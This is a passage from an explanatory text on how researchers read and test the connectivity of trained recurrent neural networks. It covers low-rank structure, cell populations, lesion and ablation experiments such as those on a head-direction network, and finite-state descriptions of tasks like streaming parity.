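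In a nonlinear network, unlike a linear one, inputs can change the effective overlaps while the weights stay fixed. They do this by changing each unit's *gain*, the slope of its activation function at its current input. A tanh unit has a gain of 1 when its input is 0, but only about 0.07 when its input is 2, where the curve is nearly flat. A unit with low gain passes on little of any further change in its input, so it contributes little to the overlaps.

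ReLU gives a simple example. The overlap in the four-unit network is 2, which would double the activity at every step without ReLU. ReLU sets the losing group to zero, so only half of the units contribute and the effective overlap is 1, the value at which a network that updates in discrete steps keeps its activity constant.

### Which tasks need distinct populations

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, represent each unit as a point whose coordinates are its entries in the connectivity vectors. For one pattern and one input, unit i has the coordinates m_i, u_i and v_i, and the network is a cloud of N points. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) defines a *population* as a cluster in this cloud that follows a multivariate normal distribution. The number of populations is independent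 of the rank, so a network with one pattern can have several populations.

In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020) asked what rank and how many cell populations a task requires. They first trained networks to find the lowest rank that could perform the task. They then fitted a normal distribution to the cloud of units, drew new weights from it and tested the resulting network. If the new network succeeds, the task depends only on the overlaps, not on a particular arrangement of units. If it fails, the fit needs more populations.

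| Task | Lowest rank | Fewest populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one noisy signal | 1 | 1 |
| Combine evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two frequencies across a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Judge one of two signals, depending on context | 1 | 2 |
| The same with n contexts | 1 | n |
| Say whether two stimuli match across a delay | 2 | 2 |

Remembering one quantity while comparing it with another takes a second pattern. Changing the relation between input and output takes a second population.

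In the context task, a single pattern accumulates evidence, and the network has to let signal A into the loop in one context and signal B in the other. Suppose the weights from signal A have an overlap of 1 with v in half of the units, and the weights from signal B have an overlap of 1 with v in the other half. The cue for context A pushes the B half onto the flat part of tanh, which lowers its average gain to 0.1, while the A half keeps a gain of 0.9. Averaged over the network, the effective overlap is 0.45 for signal A and 0.05 for signal B. The cue for context B swaps these two values.

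A single normal population centred on zero cannot do this. If its overlap is 0.5 with each signal, a lower gain reduces both overlaps by the same factor, so it cannot favour one signal over the other. Zhang, Feng and Min build a rank-3 network for a similar task in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, and point out that extra patterns do not remove the need for more than one population.

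However, the argument is statistical, so the units of a network that "needs two populations" need not form two separate clusters. A mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate a cloud of any shape. A continuous cloud that is not normal could therefore support the same switching, and the fitted number of populations would then reflect the cloud's shape rather than the number of real kinds of unit.

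### What a block means in this description

The average weight from one population to another equals the average of u in the receiving population times the average of v in the sending one, divided by N. With several patterns, we add up these products. Blocks therefore appear only when populations differ in their average weights. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* treats Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, as a limiting case of the same theory. Every entry of their patterns is +1 or −1, so units with the same entries have identical connections and the sorted matrix consists of uniform blocks.

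In the context example, the entries of u and v can average zero in both halves. Every block of W then averages zero, although the two halves have different functions. The halves differ in how a unit's input weights correlate with its entry in v. W does not contain the input weights, so no ordering of W alone could reveal this difference.

Sorting by selectivity can miss such populations too. Ostojic and Fusi describe feedforward networks trained on a context task. When the output weights started large, training changed little else, so the input weights stayed random and the units' responses showed no groups. When the output weights started small, training also changed the input weights, and groups appeared in the responses. Both networks had the same kind of structure in the correlation between input and output weights. Ostojic and Fusi therefore think that the task requires the structure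 in connectivity, and that the groups in selectivity result from how training went.

### Finding the part of a full-rank matrix that matters

All of these networks were designed to have low rank, a limit that ordinary training does not impose. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on the context task and another 20 to produce sine waves of a requested frequency. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity, but the weight matrices stayed high-dimensional throughout training.

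The standard way to split a matrix into patterns is the singular value decomposition, which orders them by size. Keeping only the largest ones worked poorly. Typical networks needed 88 of the 100 patterns on the context task and 86 on the sine task to bring the error within four times that of the full network. Adding a pattern could also make performance worse. One network handled a set of trials correctly with 60 patterns, but with 61 it made choice 2 on trials that called for choice 1. The extra pattern had slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, and the network could not recover.

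Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by what their removal does to the next state. For a unit vector a, they removed a from the columns of W:

```
W_without_a = W - a (a^T W)
```

"Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks" starts the network in a state it visits during the task and runs it for one small time step, once with the full weight matrix and once with one direction removed from the matrix. It searches for the direction whose removal changes the resulting state most. It repeats this search at more than 100 states along the average trajectories and combines the results into a ranked list of *operative dimensions*.

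| Task | Operative dimensions of the columns | Operative dimensions of the rows | Patterns ordered by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent choice | 15 | 27 | 88 |
| Sine waves | 29 | 41 | 86 |

Each figure is the number that restored the original performance. Those in the last column come from one example network per task. The reduced networks also followed nearly the same path through their states as the full ones, and matching the path is a stricter test than matching the output. The same number of dimensions worked much less well when the states were chosen at random instead of along the trajectories.

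The column version of this method in effect collects the recurrent inputs that the units receive during the task and extracts their main directions. If r is the list of unit activities in some state, the recurrent input to the units is W r, and removing a from the columns removes the part of W r that lies along a. The most damaging a is therefore the direction of W r. We would expect low-dimensional activity to lead to a short list of directions, and Krause and colleagues note a tight link between the two. Networks that had to produce up to five sine waves at once had higher-dimensional activity and needed more operative dimensions.

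Computing separate lists of dimensions for separate conditions gave the most informative result. A network built from the dimensions for context 1 performed poorly in context 2, and vice versa, whereas the dimensions for one choice worked fairly well for the other. This suggests that training used different parts of the matrix for the two contexts and largely the same part for the two choices. Krause and colleagues could not see this division in the weight matrix or in the contributions of individual units.

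The fifteen directions show which part of the matrix to study, but each is a mixture of 100 units, and someone still has to work out what the network calculates with them. The result also applies only to the states that Krause and colleagues sampled. A direction that seems irrelevant in those states might matter for an unusual input, and the researchers acknowledge that average trajectories can miss states that individual trials pass through.

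### Fitting a low-rank substitute

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, train a low-rank network to reproduce the recorded activity of every unit in the original network, without using its weight matrix. Their method, LINT, increases the rank until the fit stops improving. Each unit in the low-rank network corresponds to one unit in the original, so a claim about a unit in one network can be checked in the other.

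The first test of LINT used low-rank networks with 512 units, for which the right answer was known. R² is the share of the variance in activity that the substitute reproduced.

| Task (rank) | Correlation with the original weights | Correlation of effective weights | R² for activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision between two choices (1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Context-dependent choice (1) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
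| Memory for a first stimulus (2) | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Delayed match (2) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The activities matched closely, but the weights matched only moderately. This is because, as the derivation for a linear network shows, the vector v affects the activity only through its overlaps with u and with the input vectors. The context task has four input vectors, so only five overlaps matter, and v, which has 512 entries, can vary in the remaining 507 directions without changing the activity. Valente and colleagues removed this free part from both networks and compared what remained, which they call the *effective connectivity*.

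This correction is exact only for linear units. In a network with two populations, overlaps of +1 in one and −1 in the other could cancel out but still affect the activity if the populations had different gains. The lower correlation in the delayed-match task shows that a nearly perfect fit to activity does not guarantee the right effective weights.

LINT is mainly used on networks without a rank limit. Valente and colleagues trained such networks to 100% accuracy on the context task and the delayed-match task. Substitutes of rank 1 and rank 2 reproduced the networks' activity well. The substitutes also performed the tasks when connected to the original output weights, although LINT had not trained them to do so. On the context task, keeping only the largest patterns of the original matrix required a rank of 4 or 5 to do as well, and a much higher rank under some training settings. On a harder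 task, reporting the K-th most recent of a series of pulses, the rank needed grew in proportion to K.

A low-rank substitute can exist even when W has no low-rank structure. Suppose that the unit activities are always some multiple of one list p. Then only the product W p affects what happens, and the matrix

```
W_substitute = (W p) p^T / (p·p)
```

gives exactly the same recurrent input at every step, though it has rank 1 whatever W looks like. For 100 units, W has 10,000 entries, of which the activity constrains just 100 combinations. If the activity fills k dimensions, a substitute of rank k or less exists for the same reason. A good fit of low rank therefore reveals that the activity is simple, and by itself it says very little about individual connections.

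Evidence for a mechanism has to come from predicting something that was not used in the fit. Valente and colleagues made such a prediction for the context task. They clustered the weights of the rank-1 substitute and found two populations with strong connections from the context cues and a third without them. In each context, the cues changed the gains of the two populations in opposite directions, as in the mechanism described above. Silencing either population in the substitute ruined performance in one context but did not impair it in the other. Silencing the same units in the original network caused the same failures.

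That experiment justifies calling the two populations part of the original network's mechanism. It supports claims about groups of units but not about single weights, because most weights in the substitute are inaccurate. The substitute revealed the populations, which were not visible when the original network's own weights from the context cues were plotted.

Valente and colleagues also applied LINT to recordings from two monkeys performing a context task, with 727 neurons in one animal and 574 in the other. On conditions left out of the fit, rank-1 networks explained 66% and 57% of the variance, and higher ranks added little. In the fitted networks, 570 of the 727 units and 389 of the 574 had small weights, and silencing them did not significantly affect the networks' performance. The study did not test the prediction that the monkeys could do the task without the corresponding neurons.

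### Noise and the dimensions of activity

LINT fits trajectories produced without random variation from trial to trial. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* extends the approach to networks with noise, so the fitted model also reproduces how much trials differ. In recordings from rodents, macaques and humans, this method found lower-dimensional dynamics than existing methods. If the activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU, the method can also find all the fixed points of a fitted network, using an amount of computation that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of units.

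*Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) shows that a low-rank network has low-dimensional activity only if the noise entering it is also low-dimensional. If every unit receives its own noise, the activity can spread over many dimensions even though the recurrent connections contain only a few patterns. Counting the dimensions of activity can therefore overestimate the rank of W, whereas the rank-1 substitute above underestimates it.

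### Two mechanisms with similar average activity

Limiting the rank can also predetermine which mechanism a researcher will find. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a network to ignore the irrelevant signal in a context task. Both involve the *selection vector*, the direction in which an input must push the activity for the network to accumulate it. In *input modulation*, the context changes the direction in which a signal pushes the activity, while the selection vector stays the same. In *selection-vector modulation*, each signal pushes in the same direction in both contexts, and the selection vector turns towards the direction of the relevant signal.

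With a single pattern, v determines the selection vector, so the context cannot change that vector's direction. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in many trained networks of rank 1, all of which used input modulation, and note that it can also be proved. They then built by hand a network of rank 3 that used only selection-vector modulation. In this network, each signal first activates its own pattern, which then drives the pattern that accumulates evidence. When they averaged the activity over trials and projected it onto the usual axes for choice and signal, both kinds of network represented the irrelevant signal clearly, so its presence could not show which mechanism a network used.

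This weakens any conclusion about mechanism drawn from the monkey recordings. Valente and colleagues fitted averaged activity with a single pattern, so their substitute network could reproduce the switch only through input modulation, whatever the monkeys' neurons were doing. The small gain from higher ranks does not show which mechanism the monkeys used, because the two mechanisms can produce such similar averages. Silencing a population might not distinguish them either, since Zhang and colleagues' rank-3 network also relies on several populations.

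*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* generalizes the problem. It proves, under assumptions that monkey and rat data support, that every network performing the task combines three basic solutions. It also finds that existing recordings are compatible with every possible combination. Rats trained on one version of the task all performed well but differed substantially in their neural activity and behaviour. The theory predicted a specific link between the neural and behavioural differences, and the data strongly supported it. Measurements chosen for the purpose can therefore distinguish candidate mechanisms that a close fit to average activity cannot.

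## Cutting connections to test a reading

Silencing either of the two populations that Valente and colleagues identified made the original network fail in a single context, which made their reading convincing. Such *lesions*, or ablations, set chosen weights or activities to zero. They work best when we can predict from the reading which cuts will do damage, what kind, and which will do none.

The four-unit winner-takes-all network illustrates such predictions. Let a be the average activity of units 1 and 3, and b the average activity of units 2 and 4.

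| Weights set to zero | One step without input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | a becomes max(0, a − b), b becomes max(0, b − a) | The stronger group wins |
| All between the groups | a and b stay the same | Both groups stay active |
| All within the groups | a and b become 0 | The network stores nothing |
| Those from units 2 and 4 to units 1 and 3 | a stays the same, b becomes max(0, b − a) | Units 1 and 3 win |

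If a starts at 0.2 and b at 1, the intact network chooses units 2 and 4. After the last cut, b falls by 0.2 at each step until it reaches 0, while a stays at 0.2, so the much weaker group wins. If each group should win on half of the trials, the cut network is right when a should win and wrong when b should, which gives it the same 50% accuracy as a network that guesses. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, but only the one-sided failure fits the reading. If the decision networks in which Song and colleagues found similar blocks work this way, they should fail in the same way.

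### A network that tracks heading

Rodents and fruit flies have neurons that act as a compass. Each is most active when the animal faces a particular direction, and together they keep track of the animal's heading even in darkness. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a recurrent network to do the same. The network receives its initial heading at the start of a trial, and after that only its turning speed (positive for counterclockwise, negative for clockwise). It must output the sine and cosine of its current heading for 500 steps of 25 milliseconds each.

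The network had 100 units, random starting weights and no self-connections. After training, 12 units were silent. The other 88 fell into three classes according to how their activity depended on heading and turning speed. *Compass units* responded to heading and hardly at all to speed. The other two classes, both *shifter units*, responded to heading and speed, with one more active during clockwise turns and the other during counterclockwise turns. The preferred headings of each class covered the whole circle. The untrained network showed no clear tuning of this kind.

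Cueva and colleagues sorted W by class and then by preferred heading. In this order, the connections to the compass units formed diagonal bands:

| Connections from | Excite compass units that prefer | Inhibit compass units that prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Compass units | Similar headings | Opposite headings |
| Clockwise shifters | Headings slightly clockwise of the shifter's own | Headings counterclockwise of it |
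| Counterclockwise shifters | Headings slightly counterclockwise of the shifter's own | Headings clockwise of it |

At any moment, the active units of each class form a *bump*, a group of neighbours on the circle of preferred headings. The bands suggest that the compass units hold this bump in place and the shifters push it around the circle.

### Why an offset moves the bump

A simplified circuit shows how the push works. Suppose the bump is centred on heading θ and connection strengths follow a cosine of the difference between preferred headings. A compass unit that prefers heading φ then receives input from the other compass units in proportion to cos(φ − θ). This input is greatest for units that prefer θ, so the bump recreates itself in the same place, whatever θ is.

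Suppose that each group of shifters carries a copy of the same bump, but that its connections are offset by an angle δ. If C, L and R are the strengths of the input from the compass units, the counterclockwise shifters and the clockwise shifters, a compass unit receives

```
C cos(φ - θ) + L cos(φ - θ - δ) + R cos(φ - θ + δ)

  =  [C + (L + R) cos δ] cos(φ - θ)  +  (L - R) sin δ sin(φ - θ)
```

The cos(φ − θ) term keeps the bump in place. The sine term raises the input on one side of the bump and lowers it on the other, which moves the bump. When the two shifter groups are equally active, L − R is zero and the bump stays still.

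For example, let C, L and R all be 0.5 and δ be 60°. A counterclockwise turn changes L to 0.6 and R to 0.4, so the sine term has a strength of 0.17. Activity in Cueva and colleagues' network moves a tenth of the way towards its new value at each step, so the bump would move about 1° per step, or 40° per second. A faster turn increases the difference between L and R, which makes the bump move faster. The bump's position therefore adds up turning speed over time, as the task requires.

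The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) calls this arrangement a copy-and-offset design and concludes that the fly's heading circuit uses it. However, each shifter neuron in the fly connects to a single position on the compass, whereas a shifter unit in the trained network excites many compass units. The trained network also has inhibition behind the bump. Nobody had observed this in flies when Cueva and colleagues wrote, so they offered it as a prediction.

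### What each lesion did

The formula also predicts the effect of removing one class's outputs. If we set R to zero while the animal is standing still, L − R becomes positive and the bump should drift counterclockwise. Setting L to zero instead should make it drift clockwise, and setting both to zero should leave it in place, provided the compass units can sustain it alone. The formula gives the bump's direction of movement but not its height, which depends on the activation function. Without the compass units' outputs, nothing should hold the bump together.

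Cueva and colleagues cut all the outgoing connections of each class in turn, with these results:

| Outputs cut | While holding a heading | While turning |
|---|---|---|
| Compass units | All three bumps dissolve into diffuse activity | – |
| Clockwise shifters | All three bumps drift counterclockwise | Clockwise turns fail, counterclockwise turns are too fast |
| Counterclockwise shifters | All three bumps drift clockwise | Counterclockwise turns fail, clockwise turns are too fast |
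| Both shifter groups | The compass bump stays in place | – |

The network's reported heading drifted along with the bumps. All of this fits the predictions, including the faster turns, since removing R also increases L − R when L is already larger than R. The drift at rest shows that both shifter groups push on the compass all the time and that their pushes cancel when the animal isn't turning, which is easy to miss in the matrix.

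When the compass units' connections were restored after the temporary lesion, a bump formed again without outside input. These connections can therefore create a bump as well as preserve one. The new bump need not point in the old direction, because the lesion had erased the network's only record of it.

These lesions are better evidence for the roles of the three classes than for the offset, because they removed all of a class's outputs, including those from shifters to other shifters. A more specific test would cut only the connections from shifters to compass units, or only the inhibition behind the bump. The second cut should slow turns if Cueva and colleagues are right that this inhibition helps the bump rotate. They also show the lesions in example trials and give no averages over many networks.

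### Why the direction of a failure matters

Almost any damage to a network that stores a continuous quantity makes it perform worse. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks to hold a heading using connections mapped in the brains of four flies. The trained networks were off by 0.3° to 1.6°. Making every weight 1% larger or smaller raised the error to between 10° and 28° in all the networks they tested, while guessing would give an error of 90°. The reason is the same as for the single pattern discussed earlier, whose memory lasts only if its overlap is extremely close to 1. Yad and Nabila also silenced a class of inhibitory neurons called Δ7, and the error rose in all 31 networks that had formed a ring of stable states. This result is compatible with an important role for Δ7, but we can infer little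 from it about what that role is, because so many other changes would also have raised the error.

Suppose nine in ten arbitrary lesions of a given size lower accuracy. If a correct reading guarantees a drop, then observing a drop multiplies the odds in favour of the reading by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Suppose instead that arbitrary lesions make the bump drift, half clockwise and half counterclockwise. Two independent, correct predictions of direction then multiply the odds by four. The double lesion in Cueva and colleagues' network is even stronger evidence, because cutting more connections repaired the drift that cutting fewer had caused, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

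Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested for specific kinds of failure in a network that controls an agent on a virtual track. The agent has to stop in an unmarked reward zone, which it can find only by adding up its own speed over time. The two main dimensions of the network's activity traced a loop that corresponded to position on the track. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan held these dimensions at the values for a place far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere when they held them at the values for the zone or just before it. Because the agent's behaviour matched the imposed location, this is much better evidence that the loop represents location than a fall in reward would have been.

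### Deleting whole blocks and shuffling weights

Researchers can also choose which connections to cut using groups of units defined before the matrix is sorted, such as excitatory and inhibitory units. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, trained networks that followed Dale's principle to produce a rising output after either 3 or 6 seconds. A constant input indicated the interval in one version of the task, and one of two brief cues indicated it in the other. Each network had 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units, which divides W into four blocks. They deleted each block in 20 networks for each version of the task.

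Deleting all connections among the excitatory units did little harm, although this block contains 64% of the entries in W. Each of the other three deletions damaged the networks badly, and deleting the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units caused the largest error. Without connections among excitatory units, every loop through which activity can feed back on itself must pass through an inhibitory unit. Since deleting them did little harm, these networks can keep time almost entirely with such loops, much as the working-memory networks that Chotibut and colleagues studied kept their memory in an inhibitory core.

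The harmful deletions are harder to interpret. The connections from inhibitory to excitatory units were also the densest and, on average, the strongest, and removing them leaves the excitatory units with no inhibition from within the network. The output might fail because those connections measure time, or because they keep activity within a workable range. If a reading predicted whether the output would come too early or too late, testing that prediction would distinguish these explanations better than measuring the size of the error.

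Zhou and colleagues also deleted units according to how they represented time. "Scaling" units stretched their activity to fit the longer interval, "absolute" units were active at the same moment in both intervals, and the remaining units had unrelated activity in the two. With the constant input, deleting the inhibitory scaling units did the most harm. With the brief cues, deleting one class was not clearly more harmful than deleting another. Scaling units were also the most common class in the networks with the constant input, so a fair comparison would have to delete equal numbers from each class.

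Shuffling the weights is a more drastic intervention that addresses the more basic question of whether their arrangement matters or only their overall statistics. Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, started with random networks of 800 units whose activity was chaotic, so that a tiny difference between two starting states grew about a thousandfold per second. They trained each network to reproduce a two-second stretch of its own activity, recorded without noise after a brief input pulse. After training, small differences no longer grew during those two seconds.

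Training had also changed the distribution of the weights, producing more very strong connections and raising the median strength from 0.136 to 0.147. Laje and Buonomano then shuffled one trained network's weights among its existing connections, which preserved the distribution and the pattern of which units were connected. The stability disappeared, so neither feature could explain it.

But a shuffle destroys every arrangement at once, so we can't tell from it which one was responsible. Laje and Buonomano found that training had strengthened rings of three connected units and that shuffling changed these rings more than it changed other triplets. They suggest that the rings contribute to stability. Testing this would require shuffling the weights while preserving the rings, or weakening only the rings. W is also only part of the explanation, because a different input pulse to the same trained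 network still produced chaotic activity.

### Cutting couplings between patterns

When a network's units don't fall into classes, a researcher can lesion patterns of activity instead. Dräger did this with *Schur coordinates*, which rewrite W as an ordered list of perpendicular patterns. Each pattern (or pair of patterns) acts only on itself and on those earlier in the list. The matrix is written W = Q T Q^T, where the columns of Q are the patterns and the entries of T below its diagonal blocks are zero. The diagonal blocks determine how each pattern or pair would grow, fade or rotate by itself, and the entries above them are the one-way couplings from later patterns to earlier ones.

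Here is T for two patterns, with and without its coupling:

```
with the coupling       without it

0.9   2                 0.9   0
0     0.5               0     0.5
```

Suppose only the second pattern is active, at a level of 1, and the units are linear. With the coupling, the first pattern's activity rises to 2, then 2.8, then 3.02 before it fades. Without the coupling, it stays at zero. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at eigenvalues would miss the difference.

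Dräger ordered the patterns by the size of their eigenvalues and called those within 10% of the largest the leading patterns. He could then delete the couplings among the leading patterns, from the rest to the leading patterns, or among the rest, without retraining. One network of 72 tanh units had learned to keep repeating a sequence of eight symbols after its input stopped.

| Couplings deleted | Accuracy |
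|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Among the rest | 100% |
| Among the leading patterns | 88% |
| From the rest to the leading patterns | 64% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The lesions differ greatly in size. Of the 72 patterns, 64 were leading, so there are at most 28 couplings among the other eight, and it is not very surprising that the network could do without them. But deleting the 512 couplings from the other eight to the leading patterns did more harm than deleting the about 2,000 among the leading ones, so the number of deleted entries can't explain that difference.

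In networks of 64 units trained on other tasks, the same kinds of cuts had quite different effects. An error of 1 in this table is as bad as always giving the average answer.

| Task | Error before | Increase after cutting couplings from the rest to the leading patterns | Increase after cutting couplings among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember three switches | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Produce a sine wave | 0.004 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
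| Accumulate one of two signals, depending on context | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

Dräger also divided the damage from each cut by the share of T it removed. By this measure, the couplings from the rest to the leading patterns were more sensitive in the sine task, although cutting them did less total damage.

These results show where a network is fragile, but they don't test a reading, because nobody had predicted from an algorithm which couplings should matter. Dräger also warns that a cut may be harmless because little of the network's activity lies along the directions the cut affects. Checking this would require measuring how much of the activity lies along the deleted patterns.

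Hawes and Nolan split the weight matrix W into patterns by singular value decomposition and found that the two largest tracked location. The agent could obtain more than 75% of the rewards with only five patterns, but it needed at least 224 to obtain more than 99%. It also needed many of the weaker patterns when its speeds differed from those in training. Hawes and Nolan suspected that the weaker patterns correct errors in the location estimate.

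Hawes and Nolan tested this by changing the agent's speed for a single step. In the intact network, the activity of the two main patterns was briefly wrong and returned to the correct value one step later. When they removed all the other patterns just before that step, the activity did not recover and ended up too high or too low depending on the agent's location. Cutting the inputs from the weaker patterns to the two main ones also reduced reward on unmarked trials to zero, whereas cutting inputs to the weaker patterns had almost no effect. The single-step test is more convincing because it shows the network failing to make the predicted correction. It also shows that patterns a low-rank description would discard can have a definite function.

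### Silencing cell types in a model of mirror neurons

*Mirror neurons* are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Experimenters can't yet silence only these neurons in a living monkey, because they are intermingled with other cells. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) silenced them in a model instead. They trained networks of 355 units to reproduce the activity of 355 neurons recorded in three areas of the macaque brain (AIP, F5 and F6) while monkeys grasped objects or watched a person grasp them.

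Guglielmi and colleagues set the activity of chosen units to zero and measured how well a separate classifier could still detect from the network's activity whether the trial called for a grasp. They silenced equal numbers of units of each type, selecting them at random 50 times in each of 20 trained networks. Silencing inhibitory units impaired classification the most. Among excitatory units in F5 and F6, silencing non-mirror units impaired classification of the monkey's own actions more than silencing mirror units did. In AIP, silencing excitatory mirror units had the larger effect on classification of other people's actions.

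The mirror and non-mirror units did not differ on any of the study's connectivity measures, so the lesions revealed a difference that summary statistics of W did not show. Using equal numbers and many random selections rules out some trivial explanations, but it doesn't make the lesions equally strong, because inhibitory units had more connections than excitatory ones.

The larger problem is that this model has no behaviour to impair, so the damage is measured with a classifier trained on intact activity. That classifier can fail because the information is gone or because it is still there in an unfamiliar form. Guglielmi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is indirect. Training a new classifier on the damaged network would show whether the information survives. Dräger, by contrast, avoided retraining the output weights because he wanted to know whether the original network still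 worked as a whole.

### Parts that compensate for each other

A harmless lesion doesn't prove that a part is unimportant. If either of two units can do a job, deleting one of them changes nothing, so someone who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Cutting one unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, but deleting the whole unit, including that connection and ten others, made little difference. This can happen because a unit that loses its self-inhibition may keep sending a wrong signal, while a deleted unit sends nothing. Similarly, removing one group of Cueva and colleagues' shifters causes drift, but removing both groups does not.

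The remedy is to lesion parts in combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. For each unit, they compared the network's score with and without that unit while various sets of other units were missing, and averaged the differences. With two interchangeable units, each makes a difference only when the other is missing. If the task is worth one point, each gets a Shapley value of one half, whereas single lesions would give both zero. In the game-playing network, the unit that had seemed unimportant ranked as the most influential.

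A network of 100 units has 2^100 possible combinations of lesions, so researchers have to sample them. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orderings. Many combinations also damage the network so badly that its behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works. A reading makes the search much shorter, because researchers can use it to choose which pairs to test. They could discover that the two shifter groups cancel, for example, without testing every pair of units.

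### States that the network never visits

Setting a unit's activity to zero removes more than the information it carries. A sigmoid unit is half active even without input, so zeroing it also takes away input that its targets always had. The network may then fail because it is in a state that never occurred in training.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem can arise even if every inserted value is normal on its own. Suppose two units' activities always stay within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

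Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. It is misleading if it activates units that are normally silent, because those units can produce the expected failure or success by a route the intact network never uses. ReLU networks are prone to this because a unit whose total input always stays below zero may become active for the first time when a lesion removes some of its inhibition.

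One remedy is to replace a unit's activity with a typical value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends the unit's average activity or its activity on another randomly chosen input. Either replacement keeps the network closer to its usual states and removes only the information that varies from one input to another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that does the least damage, so that the remaining damage reflects, as far as possible, the missing information.

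Replacing a unit's activity with a typical value isn't always less harmful than setting it to zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that using zero did significantly less harm than using the average. This can happen when the average is itself unusual. For example, a unit that is silent on 90% of inputs and has an activity of 10 on the rest averages 1, a value it never takes.

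The compass units would have the same problem, because their activity averaged over all headings is spread evenly around the circle, a state the intact network is never in. Copying each unit's activity from a different trial than the others would combine fragments of many bumps. It would be better to copy the activity of all the units together from one trial with another heading. The network should then output that heading and keep track of turns from there, which is a much more specific prediction than that the network will fail.

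Researchers can also check whether a lesion has produced abnormal activity. Hawes and Nolan removed one dimension that accounted for only 4.1% of the variance in activity, and performance on unmarked trials fell by 93%. The activity stayed close to its usual path and individual units stayed within their normal range, so an abnormal state probably doesn't explain the drop. When they multiplied all recurrent weights by 1.1, reward also collapsed, but the activity went far outside its normal region.

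A small disturbance can also grow for hundreds of steps in a recurrent network, so by the end of a trial, a lesioned network may be failing in ways that have little to do with the missing connections. Cutting the connections only briefly limits this problem. If a function stops when the connections are cut and resumes when they are restored, as the bump did in the heading network, the failure did not depend on lasting disruption elsewhere.

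### Damage to something that everything needs

A part can be necessary for a behaviour without being the mechanism that produces it. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games they tested, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these transistors perform simple operations such as addition and are not specific to that game.

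Comparing a lesion with random lesions of the same size is a common precaution but not a sufficient one, as Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each of six tasks, they identified a *circuit* in transformer language models, the set of components that seemed to matter most for the task. For most of the tasks, deleting the circuit did more harm than deleting a random set with the same number and types of components, but deleting the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm. With one method of finding circuits, the average difference between deleting a task's own circuit and deleting another task's was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, because the circuits consisted largely of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

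A lesion test therefore needs a second task that uses the same inputs, outputs and general machinery but not the proposed mechanism, and the network has to keep performing that task after the cut. Cueva and colleagues' network allowed this comparison because turning left and turning right share almost everything except the shifters. If the clockwise shifters had only kept activity at a healthy level, cutting their outputs should have impaired turns in both directions.

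## Writing the reading as a program and comparing its behaviour

Cutting connections tests a reading one part at a time. To test the whole reading, a researcher can write the inferred algorithm as a program, run it on the same inputs as the network and compare the answers. If the reading is right, the program's answers should match the network's, including its mistakes, even on inputs much longer than those in training.

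When the inputs are discrete symbols, the program can often be a *finite-state machine*. It consists of a list of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol.

### Parity as a two-state machine

In the streaming parity task, a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones. After every symbol it has to output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. A machine with two states does this:

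| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

Two ReLU units without biases can carry it out:

```
W = +1  +1      W_in = -1      W_out = +1  +1
    -1  -1             +1
```

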